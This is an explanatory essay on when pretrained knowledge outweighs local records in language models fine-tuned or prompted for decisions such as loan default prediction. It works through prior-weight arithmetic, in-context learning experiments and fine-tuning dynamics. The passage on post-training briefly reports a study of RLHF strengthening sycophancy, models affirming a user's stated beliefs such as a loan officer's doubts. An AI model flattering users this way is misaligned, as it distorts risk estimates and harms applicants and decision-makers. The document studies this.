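# When pretrained knowledge overrides local data in fine-tuned decision systems

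## Two sources of a prediction: general knowledge and local records

A bank, an employer, a hospital or a forecaster can adapt a large language model to its own records and use it to make predictions. The adapted model draws on general knowledge from the text on which its developer first trained it, and on local data, meaning the records and outcomes of the population on which the organisation will use it. The two sources often agree. Where they conflict, or where the local records are few, the prediction may follow the general pattern, and the output alone does not show which source produced it.

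Suppose a lender in a fishing town trains a language model on its past loans and asks it how likely each new applicant is to default. The lender's seasonal fishermen earn most of their money in a few months of the year, yet they have defaulted on only 5% of their loans. General text would suggest a higher default rate. Acquah and Addo attribute part of the decline in lending to farming and fisheries to poor repayment in those sectors. Grace and van Anrooy (2019), in *Guidelines for micro-finance and credit services in support of small-scale fisheries*, list real or perceived risk and, in some cases, stigma against fishers among the reasons lenders stay away, although they judge the businesses generally profitable. In *Development of a credit and insurance programme for small-scale fisheries* (Gietzen, Yang and colleagues, 2022), Philippine lenders said that fishing was slightly riskier than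 other kinds of agriculture but that lending to it could still be profitable.

Populations like the invented one probably exist. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Financing small-scale fisheries in Thailand* (2022), written with APRACA, an association of rural lenders, reports interviews with 124 fishers who were clients of the state farm bank. About 5% of the borrowers had trouble repaying (23% of the 21% who reported some problem with their loans). This figure covers trouble repaying, which is not the same as default, and these clients had already passed the bank's screening.

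### How local records reach the model

Pretraining is a model's first training, on a very large body of general text. In post-training, the developer then trains the model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Both are finished before the lender starts working with the model.

The lender's table then has to become text, because text is what a language model takes in. Serialisation is the name for this step, and it can be very plain: *Transfer Learning of Tabular Data by Finetuning Large Language Models (2025)* gives the example "Age is 25. Sex is male." One row of the fishing lender's table, with the question added, might read:

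> The occupation is fisherman. The age is 41. The loan amount is 7,800 dollars. The loan purpose is engine repair. The income is seasonal. Will this borrower default? Yes or no?

The model assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The predicted risk is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

This approach goes back to *TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2022), which converted rows from nine public datasets and a set of health insurance claims to text, then trained T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, on as few as four labelled rows. The paper names an earlier method, LIFT, as its closest forerunner. *LendNova* (2026) later applied the same approach to lenders' data. Its language model for predicting credit default came within 3.63% of an industry baseline on AUC, which measures how reliably a model ranks defaulters above borrowers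 who repay.

A model can be given local data in several ways, which differ in what they change. In-context examples are labelled cases that the user places in the prompt. They influence the answer without changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) used this method, with 20 labelled rows placed before the row to be predicted. A prediction made with no labelled rows in the prompt is called zero-shot. A lender can also run each row through the language model, collect the internal numbers it computes, and train a small separate classifier on them. These numbers are called frozen features because the language model's weights don't change.

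Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on the user's own labelled examples. In full fine-tuning, every weight starts at its pretrained value and can change. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses W + BA. For a square matrix 12,288 numbers on a side, the width of GPT-3, full fine-tuning trains about 151 million entries, while a rank-two correction trains about 49,000. B starts at zero, so before the first training step the adapted model gives exactly the pretrained model's predictions. Reinforcement learning has the model produce answers and adjusts its weights according to a score for each answer.

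A result about one of these routes may not hold for another. Much of the published evidence comes from prompted models, while the lender in the example has a fine-tuned one.

### The arithmetic of a prior

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a given population, such as the share of loans that default. A prior is an expectation about the cases at hand, held before any local data arrive. The simplest way to see how a prior combines with local records is to treat the prior as a set of imaginary loans.

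Suppose the prior is a 10% default rate with the weight of 200 imaginary loans, 20 of which defaulted. The lender adds its real loans to these counts to estimate a fisherman's risk of default. With 40 loans to fishermen and 2 defaults, the estimate is 22/240, or 9.2%. With 2,000 loans and 100 defaults, it is 120/2,200, or 5.5%. The fishermen's own default rate is 5% in both cases, but a lender that rejects anyone with an estimated risk above 8% would refuse the same fisherman in the first case and approve him in the second.

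In general, write p for the prior's default rate, m for the number of imaginary loans, n for the number of local loans and k for the defaults among them. Then

estimate = (m × p + k) / (m + n) = w × p + (1 − w) × k/n, where w = m / (m + n).

The quantity w is the prior weight, the share of the prediction that comes from the prior, and it runs from 0 to 1. (In Bayesian terms the prior is a beta distribution with parameters 20 and 180, and the estimate is its mean after updating.)

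| Local loans to fishermen | Defaults | Estimated default rate | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.0% | 1.00 |
| 40 | 2 | 9.2% | 0.83 |
| 200 | 10 | 7.5% | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 5.5% | 0.09 |

Here n is the number of loans to fishermen. A lender with 50,000 loans on file may have made only 40 of them to fishermen. Such small counts are the basic reason to expect predictions for rare groups to keep following the prior long after predictions for common groups have stopped.

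For prompted models there is a theoretical argument that something like this arithmetic should emerge without anyone programming it. As *TabMosaic (2026)* summarises it, a model that learns to predict sequences drawn from a mixture of many tasks will, at its optimum, approximate the Bayesian answer:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

Here D is the set of labelled rows in the prompt, x the new row, y its outcome, and φ one possible rule connecting rows to outcomes. The prediction is an average over all such rules, giving more weight to rules that were common in training and fit the rows in D. The model need not explicitly identify which rule applies. The derivation assumes an ideal learner reading examples in a prompt, so it does not cover fine-tuning, which moves weights in small steps towards the local labels.

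None of a neural network's billions of weights stores m, the count of imaginary loans, and the prior can affect predictions strongly for one kind of applicant and weakly for another. Its influence also depends on training choices. The formula counts each loan once, but Hegselmann and colleagues fine-tuned on the same few examples 30 times for the public datasets, and each pass could move the model's weights further toward fitting the labels. A prior weight for a real model therefore summarizes how its predictions behave. *Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of this kind on prompted models.

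### Associations, memorised copies and trained habits

An adapted model that departs from the local records is not necessarily applying general knowledge. Two other things can look the same from outside.

A general association is a regularity that the model absorbed from text and can apply to cases that were never in that text. Hegselmann and colleagues found one in T0's zero-shot predictions of whether people had high incomes. To see which features drove the predictions, they fitted a logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of features, to the model's answers. Work in farming or fishing ranked 105th of 106 features, which made it the second-strongest sign of a low income. In a regression on the true incomes, it ranked 98th. The model was therefore right to associate this work with low income, but ranked it somewhat too low. Because such associations depend heavily on words, researchers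 test for them by replacing the column names with neutral codes, a condition called anonymised names. If the association is a stereotype about a group, the model has intrinsic bias. Downstream bias is a difference between groups in the adapted system's decisions or errors, and either kind of bias can occur without the other.

Memorisation is narrower than general knowledge. It means that the model can reproduce a particular dataset, or recall a particular outcome, because it was in the training text. Bordt and colleagues tested for this by giving models some consecutive rows of a public data file and asking for the next row word for word. A model can't work out the exact measurements of the next iris from a general understanding of flowers, so a correct answer shows that it has stored a copy. GPT-4, now an old model, could reproduce the whole of the Iris and Wine datasets. When they altered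 irrelevant digits and reformatted the tables, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with in-context examples fell by 6 percentage points on average on the memorised datasets and did not fall on the unfamiliar ones. Remembering outcomes can also make a model seem better at prediction than it is. GPT-4's average error in predicting the next day's NASDAQ index was 0.07% for 2020, which its training data covered, and 1.30% for 2022, which its training data did not cover.

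A lender's private loan records are unlikely to have been in any model's pretraining data. For the fishing lender, memorisation is therefore mostly a reason to distrust a vendor's accuracy figures on well-known public datasets, which the model may have memorised.

The remaining possibility is a tendency learned in post-training. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) prompted models to make hiring decisions on artificial candidate profiles, and compared ten pairs of pretrained models and their post-trained versions. The demographic effects were small before post-training. Post-training increased the advantage of female candidates by 396%, the advantage of Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. An auditor who attributed these effects to the pretraining text alone would miss the larger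 contribution of post-training.

However, the pretrained models also barely responded to qualifications, and post-training raised the weight on every qualification by 235% to 352%. Some of the growth in the demographic effects may therefore come from existing associations that had little influence until post-training made the models more responsive to the whole profile. The comparison shows that the effects grew during post-training, but it is weaker evidence that post-training created them.

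Post-training can also distort a model's risk estimates. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation (2026)* reports that pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training makes their calibration worse. If a lending model is well calibrated, about 10% of the borrowers with a predicted risk of 10% default. A lender that reads a poorly calibrated model's raw probability as a default rate may therefore go wrong, even if the model ranks applicants well. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how post-training on human preferences can strengthen a model's tendency to affirm users' stated beliefs. If a loan officer expresses a doubt about fishermen in the prompt, the model could give a fisherman a higher risk estimate as a result.

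A paired audit submits the same application twice, changing only a sign of group membership, such as a name. It would detect a gap from any of these causes but would not distinguish between them.

### Why an override may not be an error

"Override" here means that a prediction follows the prior when the local records support a different one. This is not always an error. Two defaults in 40 loans is weak evidence of a low default rate, because if the true rate among the lender's fishermen were 10%, a batch of 40 loans would still show two defaults or fewer about 22% of the time. A prediction near 9% would then be reasonable. With 100 defaults in 2,000 loans, chance is no longer a plausible explanation, since a true rate of 10% would produce about 200 defaults, and a prediction of 9% would be wrong.

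Local records can mislead when they cover only good years, just as they can when there are too few of them. The Alaska Division of Legislative Audit (2003) examined a state fund that lent to commercial fishermen and found that its finances were declining because so many of its loans were in the troubled salmon industry and many borrowers were not making their payments. A lender that had fitted its model only to records from before such a slump would have done better with a more pessimistic prior.

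Local data may also accurately record unfair treatment. In the past experiments with human employers that Wang and colleagues use as their benchmark, equally qualified Black candidates received 32% fewer positive responses than White ones. If an employer with that history fine-tunes a model on its own past decisions, the gap becomes part of what the model is trained to predict. A model that fits those decisions perfectly will reproduce the discrimination, and a prior that shifts predictions away from them may do less harm.

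Loan records contain facts about repayment rather than opinions of applicants, but only for the loans the lender made. If its officers distrusted fishermen and lent only to those who could pledge land, the 5% default rate describes that group and is weak evidence about a fisherman with no land to pledge. The general figure of 10% might be more accurate for him, or it might reflect the same distrust. The most direct way for the lender to find out is to make some loans it would otherwise have refused and see who repays.

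## How models weigh examples in a prompt against what they already expect

The balance between a prior and local examples is easiest to measure in a prompted model, because a researcher can change one example or one column name and rerun the prompt. Ma and colleagues tested five large models this way, providing local data only as in-context examples: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B.

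### Column names matter most when examples are few

One set of experiments used 20 real tabular datasets from nine fields, with targets such as soil strength, drug solubility and the number of passengers on a bus route. The researchers gave each model between 0 and 100 labelled rows and had it predict the target value for a new row. They ran every test with and without the real column names. They also trained seven conventional methods on the same rows, and the table gives the combined result for the best three. The scores are medians of R², which is 1 when predictions are perfect, 0 when they are no better than always giving the average, and negative when they are worse.

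| Labelled rows | Without names | With names | Gain from names | Conventional methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13.4 | −0.335 | 13.1 | – |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.346 | 0.343 | −0.081 |
| 10 | 0.311 | 0.547 | 0.236 | 0.227 |
| 25 | 0.582 | 0.745 | 0.163 | 0.605 |
| 50 | 0.762 | 0.849 | 0.087 | 0.777 |
| 100 | 0.825 | 0.865 | 0.040 | 0.846 |

With no rows, the names kept the models from guessing wildly but did not make their predictions useful. General knowledge may suggest that a bus is busier on weekday mornings without giving the number of passengers on this route. Five rows gave the models much of the missing information about scale, and they predicted far better with both names and rows than with either alone. By 100 rows, the names added only 0.04. As real loans accumulate, the fishing lender's imaginary loans lose their influence in the same way.

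Memorisation is unlikely to explain this. Six of the tables were released after all five models' training cutoffs, and the models still roughly matched the conventional methods on those six at 100 rows.

Column names helped only when they matched the data. When Ma and colleagues shuffled the names among the columns, the gain from names at five rows fell from 0.343 to 0.046, and almost all of the rest came from the target's name, which was still correct. Names from an unrelated field gave no gain (−0.063). When they kept the correct names but multiplied each column by an undisclosed factor, the gain fell to 0.234, so part of the benefit had come from knowing how large such quantities usually are. Telling the models to treat the names as meaningful made almost no difference.

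Models also draw on general knowledge from the words inside cells. In the nine tables that contained text values, such as "male" and "female", the researchers first replaced those values with codes. Adding column names then raised R² by 0.274, and restoring the original words raised it by a further 0.214. A lender that audits a model by hiding the heading "occupation" but leaves "fisherman" in the cell therefore removes only part of the cue.

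### When the examples contradict the names

In ordinary data the names and the examples point the same way, so good accuracy can't show which of them a model followed. Ma and colleagues therefore built 25 tasks from textbook formulas in which two inputs play different roles. One task concerns how far a loaded beam bends:

deflection = C / (width × depth³)

In every example the beam's width equaled its depth, so the formula reduced to C divided by the fourth power of a single number. The examples therefore couldn't show which column is cubed. The models then had to predict the deflection of beams with unequal sides, where the answer depends on which column is the depth. A beam 100 mm wide and 200 mm deep bends a quarter as much as one 200 mm wide and 100 mm deep.

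For each such pair the researchers computed a relation score:

T = log(predicted ratio) / log(ratio given by the formula)

T is +1 if the model predicts a ratio of one quarter, which follows the names. T is −1 if it predicts a ratio of four, which means it has treated the width as the depth. T is 0 if it predicts the same value for both beams.

The models applied one formula or the other based on the names alone. With the correct names, median scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.98, depending on the type of formula. When the researchers swapped the two names without changing any numbers, the scores turned negative in all 25 tasks. With neutral descriptions instead of names, the scores stayed at about 0.

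To test the examples against the names, the researchers replaced one or more of the five examples in 12 of the tasks with rows in which the inputs differed and the target followed the exchanged formula. With neutral descriptions, five such rows moved the median score from 0 to −0.86. With the real names, five rows lowered it from 0.89 to −0.24, a score that took only about 2.4 rows to reach with neutral descriptions.

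These scores give a prior weight:

prior weight = (T with names − T without names) / (1 − T without names)

This is the weighted average from the loan example, rearranged. The names pull the score towards +1, and the examples pull it towards the score the model reaches without names. With five contradicting rows, the prior weight is (−0.24 + 0.86) / (1 + 0.86), or 0.33. It averages 0.43 over one to five contradicting rows.

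Prior weight varied widely around that average. It was 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Across tasks, it ranged from 0.17 for a formula about bending and twisting in a shaft to 1.00 for the shear strength of soil, where the typical prediction followed the names even when all five examples contradicted them. On the soil task, Claude Opus 4.5 still followed the names when the researchers gave it 20 examples that all contradicted them. If an organisation's local data really did depart from the textbook, this behaviour would override them.

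A high prior weight helped when none of the 20 examples could separate the two formulas. In that case, Gemini 3 Flash had an error of 17%, compared with 46% for DeepSeek-V3.2. But a low prior weight does not mean that a model learns readily from examples. Names had little influence on DeepSeek-V3.2, and examples also had little. After four contradicting rows with neutral descriptions, it had reached only −0.30, while the other four models were between −0.62 and −0.86.

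I would be wrong to read 0.43 as the prior weight of a lending model.

The formulas are exact and appear in many textbooks, whereas the link between fishing and default is a loose tendency. Nobody has shown that models' expectations about the two are equally strong.

### The Bayesian account and the flipped-label experiments

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) made an early argument that prompted models approximate Bayesian reasoning. They assumed that each training document has a hidden theme, or "concept". A biography, for instance, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. The same skill lets it infer the rule shared by the examples in a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie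 Curie was" and answer "Polish".

The mathematics shows how examples can defeat a prior. After n examples, the weight of a wrong rule relative to the right one is

(prior of wrong rule / prior of right rule) × exp(n × r)

where r is the average amount, on a logarithmic scale, by which each example favours the wrong rule. If the examples favour the right rule, r is negative and the second factor shrinks exponentially. Suppose a wrong rule was 100 times as common in training and r is −0.5. After 10 examples its relative weight is about 0.67, and after 20 it is below 0.005.

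The proof assumes that the model matches its training distribution exactly, that the rules are distinct enough to tell apart, and that the right rule is among those that generated the training text. A rule outside that set has a prior of zero, which no number of examples can raise. Xie and colleagues tested the theory on small models trained on artificial text, and in-context learning did appear. As *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

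Flipping familiar labels is a hard test of whether a model will follow the examples in its prompt, since few documents use "positive" to mean "negative". In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts with 16 flipped examples per class, then scored their answers against the true labels. A model that follows the examples should score well below 50%. Flipping the labels cut the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 90.3% to 22.5%, while small models barely changed their answers. Instruction tuning made models more resistant to the flipped labels. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned versions never fell below chance.

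Later results on small models agree. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks and found that none learned the reversed meanings from a few examples. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that performance was usually significantly worse with flipped labels, even with the largest number of examples tested.

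A model can fail the flipped-label test because its prior is strong or because it is poor at learning any rule from examples. Wei and colleagues found signs of the second cause when they replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar". Small models still lost much more accuracy than large ones, even though the new labels had no prior meaning to override. In their 2026 experiments, Ma and colleagues separated the two causes by first measuring every model without names, then counting as prior only the difference that the names made. They also replaced the verdict of "overrides" or "does not override" with a quantity that falls as contradicting examples accumulate, and showed that large, recent, post-trained models still differ widely on it.

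### How far the Bayesian account holds

If prompted models behave like Bayesian reasoners, the prior should fade at a predictable rate. To test this, Ma and colleagues compared the models with a simple Bayesian observer that allows only two possibilities, that the names are right or that they are exchanged. It starts with some probability that they are right, and each contradicting example multiplies the odds of an exchange by a fixed factor. Ma and colleagues fitted the starting probability and the factor to prompts with at most five contradicting examples out of 20, then predicted the prior weights for 8, 12, 16 and 20. The last column below gives the correlation between those predictions and the observed weights. The two columns before it come from a fit to all the prompts.

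| Model | Prior weight | Starting probability that the names are right | Change in odds per contradicting example | Correlation on unseen cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.81 | 0.92 | × 1.52 | 0.870 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.90 | × 1.35 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.41 | 0.81 | × 1.58 | 0.914 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.29 | 0.72 | × 1.22 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.04 | 0.60 | × 1.07 | −0.799 |

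For Gemini 3 Flash, a starting probability of 0.92 means odds of about 11.5 to 1 in favour of the names. At a factor of 1.52 per example, about six contradicting examples bring the odds to even. (These are medians over tasks, so the sum is only a rough guide.)

The observer described four of the models well and DeepSeek-V3.2 badly. Under the observer, names change only the starting point, but DeepSeek-V3.2 moved towards contradicting examples about twice as fast with names as without them. A formal goodness-of-fit test did not reject the observer for any model, even though DeepSeek-V3.2's later behaviour ran opposite to the observer's prediction. The test is therefore not very demanding, and the predictions on unseen cases are better evidence.

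Even those predictions test only the shape of the decline, because the weight of each example was a free parameter in the fit. The fitted weights are small. The examples contained no errors, so a reader who recognised the formula and trusted the numbers would have needed only one contradicting row to see that the columns were swapped. Some caution is sensible when a single odd row might be a typing mistake, but it is much harder to defend when all 20 rows agree.

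Coin tosses allow a stricter test because the correct weight of the evidence is known exactly. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave nine open-weight models of 8 to 397 billion parameters the same 64 tosses, either written out in full or summarized as counts. They then added new tosses and used the change in each model's estimate to calculate how many new tosses would carry the same weight as its old belief. For a Bayesian reasoner, that number is 64 in both cases. For the models, it ranged from 20 to 53 with the full record and from 9 to 151 with the summary, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

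This quantity plays the same role as the 200 imaginary loans in the lender's prior. If the result carries over to loans, a model could give the same estimate whether a prompt lists 40 fishermen one by one or states that 2 of 40 defaulted, but revise that estimate quite differently after the next ten loans. Written-out reasoning reduced this problem. When a reasoning step first put the counts into the text, the model gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form, although its answer also followed the written count when the count was wrong. Ma and colleagues switched off extended reasoning for their contradiction experiments, so their prior weights may not hold for models that reason before they answer.

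Bayesian predictions must also be consistent with one another. Suppose a model reads the lender's 40 loans, invents ten more, and then predicts the next one. Averaged over many repetitions, this prediction should equal the one it makes from the 40 loans alone, because the invented loans contain no new information. This is called the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested it on simple artificial data with Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It held over short invented sequences, but the predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also failed to shrink with more data as a Bayesian reasoner's would. These models are old, but Ma and colleagues did not test for this property, so newer models that fit the observer well may still drift in the same way.

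The Bayesian account therefore predicts the direction of change well, with models relying less on their prior as the prompt includes more examples that contradict it. It predicts poorly how many examples a particular model will need, so an organisation has to measure that on its own task and in the format it will use.

### Definitions, corrections and confidence

Organisations also try to correct a model's expectations by telling it what a category means. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) studied this with nine prompted models that labelled online comments as toxic or not. Some of the datasets count only attacks on a group's identity as toxic, while others count any insult. Each model first labelled the comments with no definition, then labelled them again with definitions, labelled examples or both.

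The new prompts corrected only 34.8% of first errors, with models ranging from 27.8% to 44.2%. This figure is hard to interpret because it appears to pool prompts that gave the right definition with prompts that deliberately gave a definition from another dataset. Two further experiments avoid this problem. In one, the researchers followed up on first errors from six of the models over three turns, giving examples, then the correct definition, then a request to reconsider. This corrected 18.7% of the errors, though the models could see their earlier answers, which may have anchored them. In the other, on irony and subjectivity, labelled examples alone corrected 45.0% of first errors.

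People disagree about what is toxic, and a comment such as "noob" is hard to judge without the context of the game, so some of those surviving errors may not come from a prior. But there is some evidence that prior concepts matter. The researchers asked each model to describe toxicity in its own words and measured how closely the description matched each dataset's definition. Within a dataset, models with closer descriptions tended to be more accurate (a partial correlation of 0.41), whereas models better able to reproduce the dataset's text did not.

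The models stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, which gave some indication of how hard an error would be to correct. New prompts corrected 51.8% of errors made with a confidence of 60 to 70, but only 20.8% of those made with a confidence above 90. Adding instructions is therefore least likely to correct the mistakes a model is most confident about.

The models' confidence was almost no help in detecting a wrong definition. Models flagged fewer comments when given a narrow borrowed definition and more when given a broad one, but their average confidence stayed between 85.0% and 90.6% under every definition, right or wrong, compared with 87.0% with no definition. If the lender's prompt defines default as 30 days late when its records use 90, a confident answer would not indicate that the definition is right.

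### Why the result does not carry over to fine-tuning

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) notes that researchers often contrast learning from a prompt with learning that adjusts the weights. The theory of Xie and colleagues covers only learning from a prompt. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* states that gradient training is not a Bayesian update of the weights just because a model's predictions look Bayesian.

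Fine-tuning can depart far from a Bayesian update when it passes over the same records repeatedly. With 40 loans to fishermen and 2 defaults, the lender's estimate was 9.2%. If 30 passes had the effect of 1,200 new loans with 60 defaults, the estimate would fall to 5.7%, although the lender had learned nothing new after the first pass. Real training does not follow this formula either, because the result also depends on the size of each step and when training stops. Because the model uses the same weights for all borrowers, a step that corrects its prediction for a farmer can also change its prediction for a fisherman.

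Fine-tuning can also change how a model reads evidence in later prompts. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, compared versions of Gemma-2 9B on a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights to a user with hidden preferences, then sees which flight the user chose. One version had been fine-tuned on the users' true choices, and another on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which are sometimes wrong because it still has too little evidence. On new users, the version trained on true choices agreed with the ideal assistant 69% of the time, and the version trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations agreed 84% of the time. The original model was near the chance level of one third. A lender that fine-tunes on repayment records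 is also training on true outcomes, so its model may get better at predicting default but still give too much or too little weight to new cases that a loan officer adds to the prompt.

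## What fine-tuning overwrites and what it leaves in place

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, and the local records determine how far those weights move. How much pretrained knowledge survives therefore depends on which weights the records change and how often.

### Why a perfect fit can preserve the prior

Suppose a model gives each loan a risk score using two weights:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

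Here x₁ is 1 if the borrower is a fisherman and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 if the borrower's income is seasonal and 0 otherwise. In the lender's records every fisherman has a seasonal income and no other borrower does, so x₁ = x₂ in every row. If the correct score for these fishermen is 2, any two weights that sum to 2 fit the records perfectly.

Gradient descent, the usual method of fine-tuning, changes each weight in small steps that reduce the error. Because the two inputs are always equal, every step changes both weights by the same amount. Their sum moves to 2, but their difference keeps its pretrained value.

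| Pretrained weights | Fine-tuned weights | Fisherman with seasonal income | Fisherman with steady wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | 2 | 0.5 |

The last column is the input (1, 0), a salaried fisherman, which never occurs in the records. The first model initially linked the risk to occupation, and the second linked it to irregular income. Both now fit every record perfectly, but the first gives a salaried fisherman three times the score the second does. A few loans to salaried fishermen would change this, but even ten thousand more loans to seasonal fishermen would not. Testing on held-back records would not reveal the problem, because x₁ = x₂ in those records too.

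The same holds for linear models of any size. Each step of gradient descent adds a combination of the training rows to the weights, so training can only move the weights in directions that are combinations of those rows. When many solutions fit the training data perfectly, gradient descent ends at the one closest to its starting point.

### Why rare groups keep more of the prior

Now give each occupation its own indicator, with a weight equal to the predicted default rate for that occupation. Each training step averages the error over all rows. If fishermen make up a share λ of the rows and the learning rate is η, each step shrinks the gap between the prediction and the fishermen's own default rate by a factor of 1 − ηλ. After t steps,

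prediction = (1 − ηλ)^t × prior + [1 − (1 − ηλ)^t] × local rate

so the prior weight is (1 − ηλ)^t. The table uses η = 0.1.

| Share of rows | Prior weight after 500 steps | Steps needed to halve the prior weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 0 | 14 |
| 10% | 0.007 | 69 |
| 1% | 0.61 | 693 |
| 0.08% | 0.96 | about 8,700 |

The bottom row shows the lender whose 50,000 loans include 40 to fishermen. After 500 steps, the model's predicted default rate for fishermen has fallen only from 10% to 9.8%.

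The prior weight here depends on fishermen's share of the records and on the length of training, rather than on the number of loans to fishermen, as it did in the arithmetic of imaginary loans. For a lender with 40 fishermen among 4,000 loans and another with 2,000 among 200,000, the prior weight would be 0.61 after 500 steps. If the prior should count as much as 200 loans, the right weights are 0.83 for the first lender and 0.09 for the second. The same training recipe would therefore give the prior too little weight in the first lender's model and far too much in the second's.

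Lenders often fix the number of passes over the data instead of the number of steps, so the prior's weight after fine-tuning depends on the number of loans. With three passes in batches of 32 rows, that weight is about 0.69 after training on 40 loans to fishermen and almost zero after 2,000. Even then, how much each loan reduces the weight depends on the batch size, the learning rate and the number of passes, none of which measures how strong the evidence is.

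### Early stopping, penalties and low rank

Early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on held-back records stops improving, protects the prior mainly for rare groups. After 100 steps, the model has lost more than 99% of its prior for a group that makes up half of the rows, but has kept 90% of its prior for a group that makes up 1%. Since common groups dominate the average accuracy, training may stop when the model has only begun to learn about the rare ones.

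A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights makes the prior weight independent of training time. If the loss includes α/2 times the squared distance from those weights, the prior weight settles at α / (α + λ). For 50,000 loans and α = 0.004, this is the same formula as for 200 imaginary loans, so 40 loans to fishermen again give a prior weight of 0.83. The lender still has to choose α. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that, with a more elaborate penalty of this type, stronger settings reduced forgetting but also made the model learn less, or more slowly.

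Other fine-tuning methods strengthen the prior less visibly. *PriFT* (2026) presents a method that weights each training target based on the probability the model assigned it before fine-tuning. This protects general knowledge from unusual or noisy targets. With a lender's records, though, it would reduce the influence of outcomes that the prior makes unlikely, including those that show the prior is wrong.

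A rank-two LoRA correction can change a layer's output in only two independent directions, so it can't give 50 occupations 50 unrelated corrections at that layer. Training will probably use those two directions to reduce total error as much as possible, which usually means correcting the common groups.

Most of the experimental evidence on LoRA concerns forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before. Forgetting is related to prior weight but does not measure it. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on several tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but final accuracy was also lower with LoRA (59.5% versus 64.5%). *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six methods that train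 few parameters and found that LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings.

Some of this advantage may come from changing the model less, rather than from low rank itself. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found that full fine-tuning also learns less and forgets less at a lower learning rate, and that some fully fine-tuned version could always learn more and forget less than LoRA. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) describes how strong LoRA updates add dominant new directions to a weight matrix, and calculates the update strength at which these directions appear. Earlier experiments had linked such directions to forgetting. A lender therefore can't assume that LoRA has kept the prior just because it trained few parameters.

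### Where the linear picture stops being a guide

The layers of a neural network multiply one another, and this alone can change the two-weight result. If each weight is a product of two equal numbers, w₁ = a₁² and w₂ = a₂², and training adjusts the a's, then the gradient on each a is proportional to a itself, so a weight that pretraining made large moves fastest. Starting from weights of (1, 0.01), gradient descent ends at about (1.98, 0.02), whereas the simple model ends at about (1.5, 0.5). Training preserves the ratio between the weights instead of their difference. As a result, fine-tuning nearly doubles the risk that the model attributes to occupation, even though the effects of occupation and income can't be separated in the records.

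Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analysed diagonal linear networks. They found that the size of the initial weights in each layer affects whether fine-tuning depends on the pretrained features, and whether it refines features or leaves them fixed. There was a general trade-off between depending on pretraining and learning new features, though some settings allowed a useful amount of both. Experiments with image classifiers and with transformers doing modular arithmetic supported the theory. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) also shows that pretraining changes which solution gradient descent tends to reach in these networks. Nobody has derived comparable formulas for a large language model.

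Language models use the same weights for everyone, so the assumption that each group has its own weight is also wrong for them. Sharing weights sometimes helps. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) describes a model whose training included survey answers from only two education groups, yet it reproduced the pattern of disagreement among all six.

Because weights are shared, fine-tuning can also damage knowledge that is absent from the new data. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), fine-tuning on new individuals caused a sharp loss of stored facts within about a hundred steps, before the model had learned much about those individuals. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) reports a similar loss in image detectors, which became worse at recognising pretrained categories missing from the new data.

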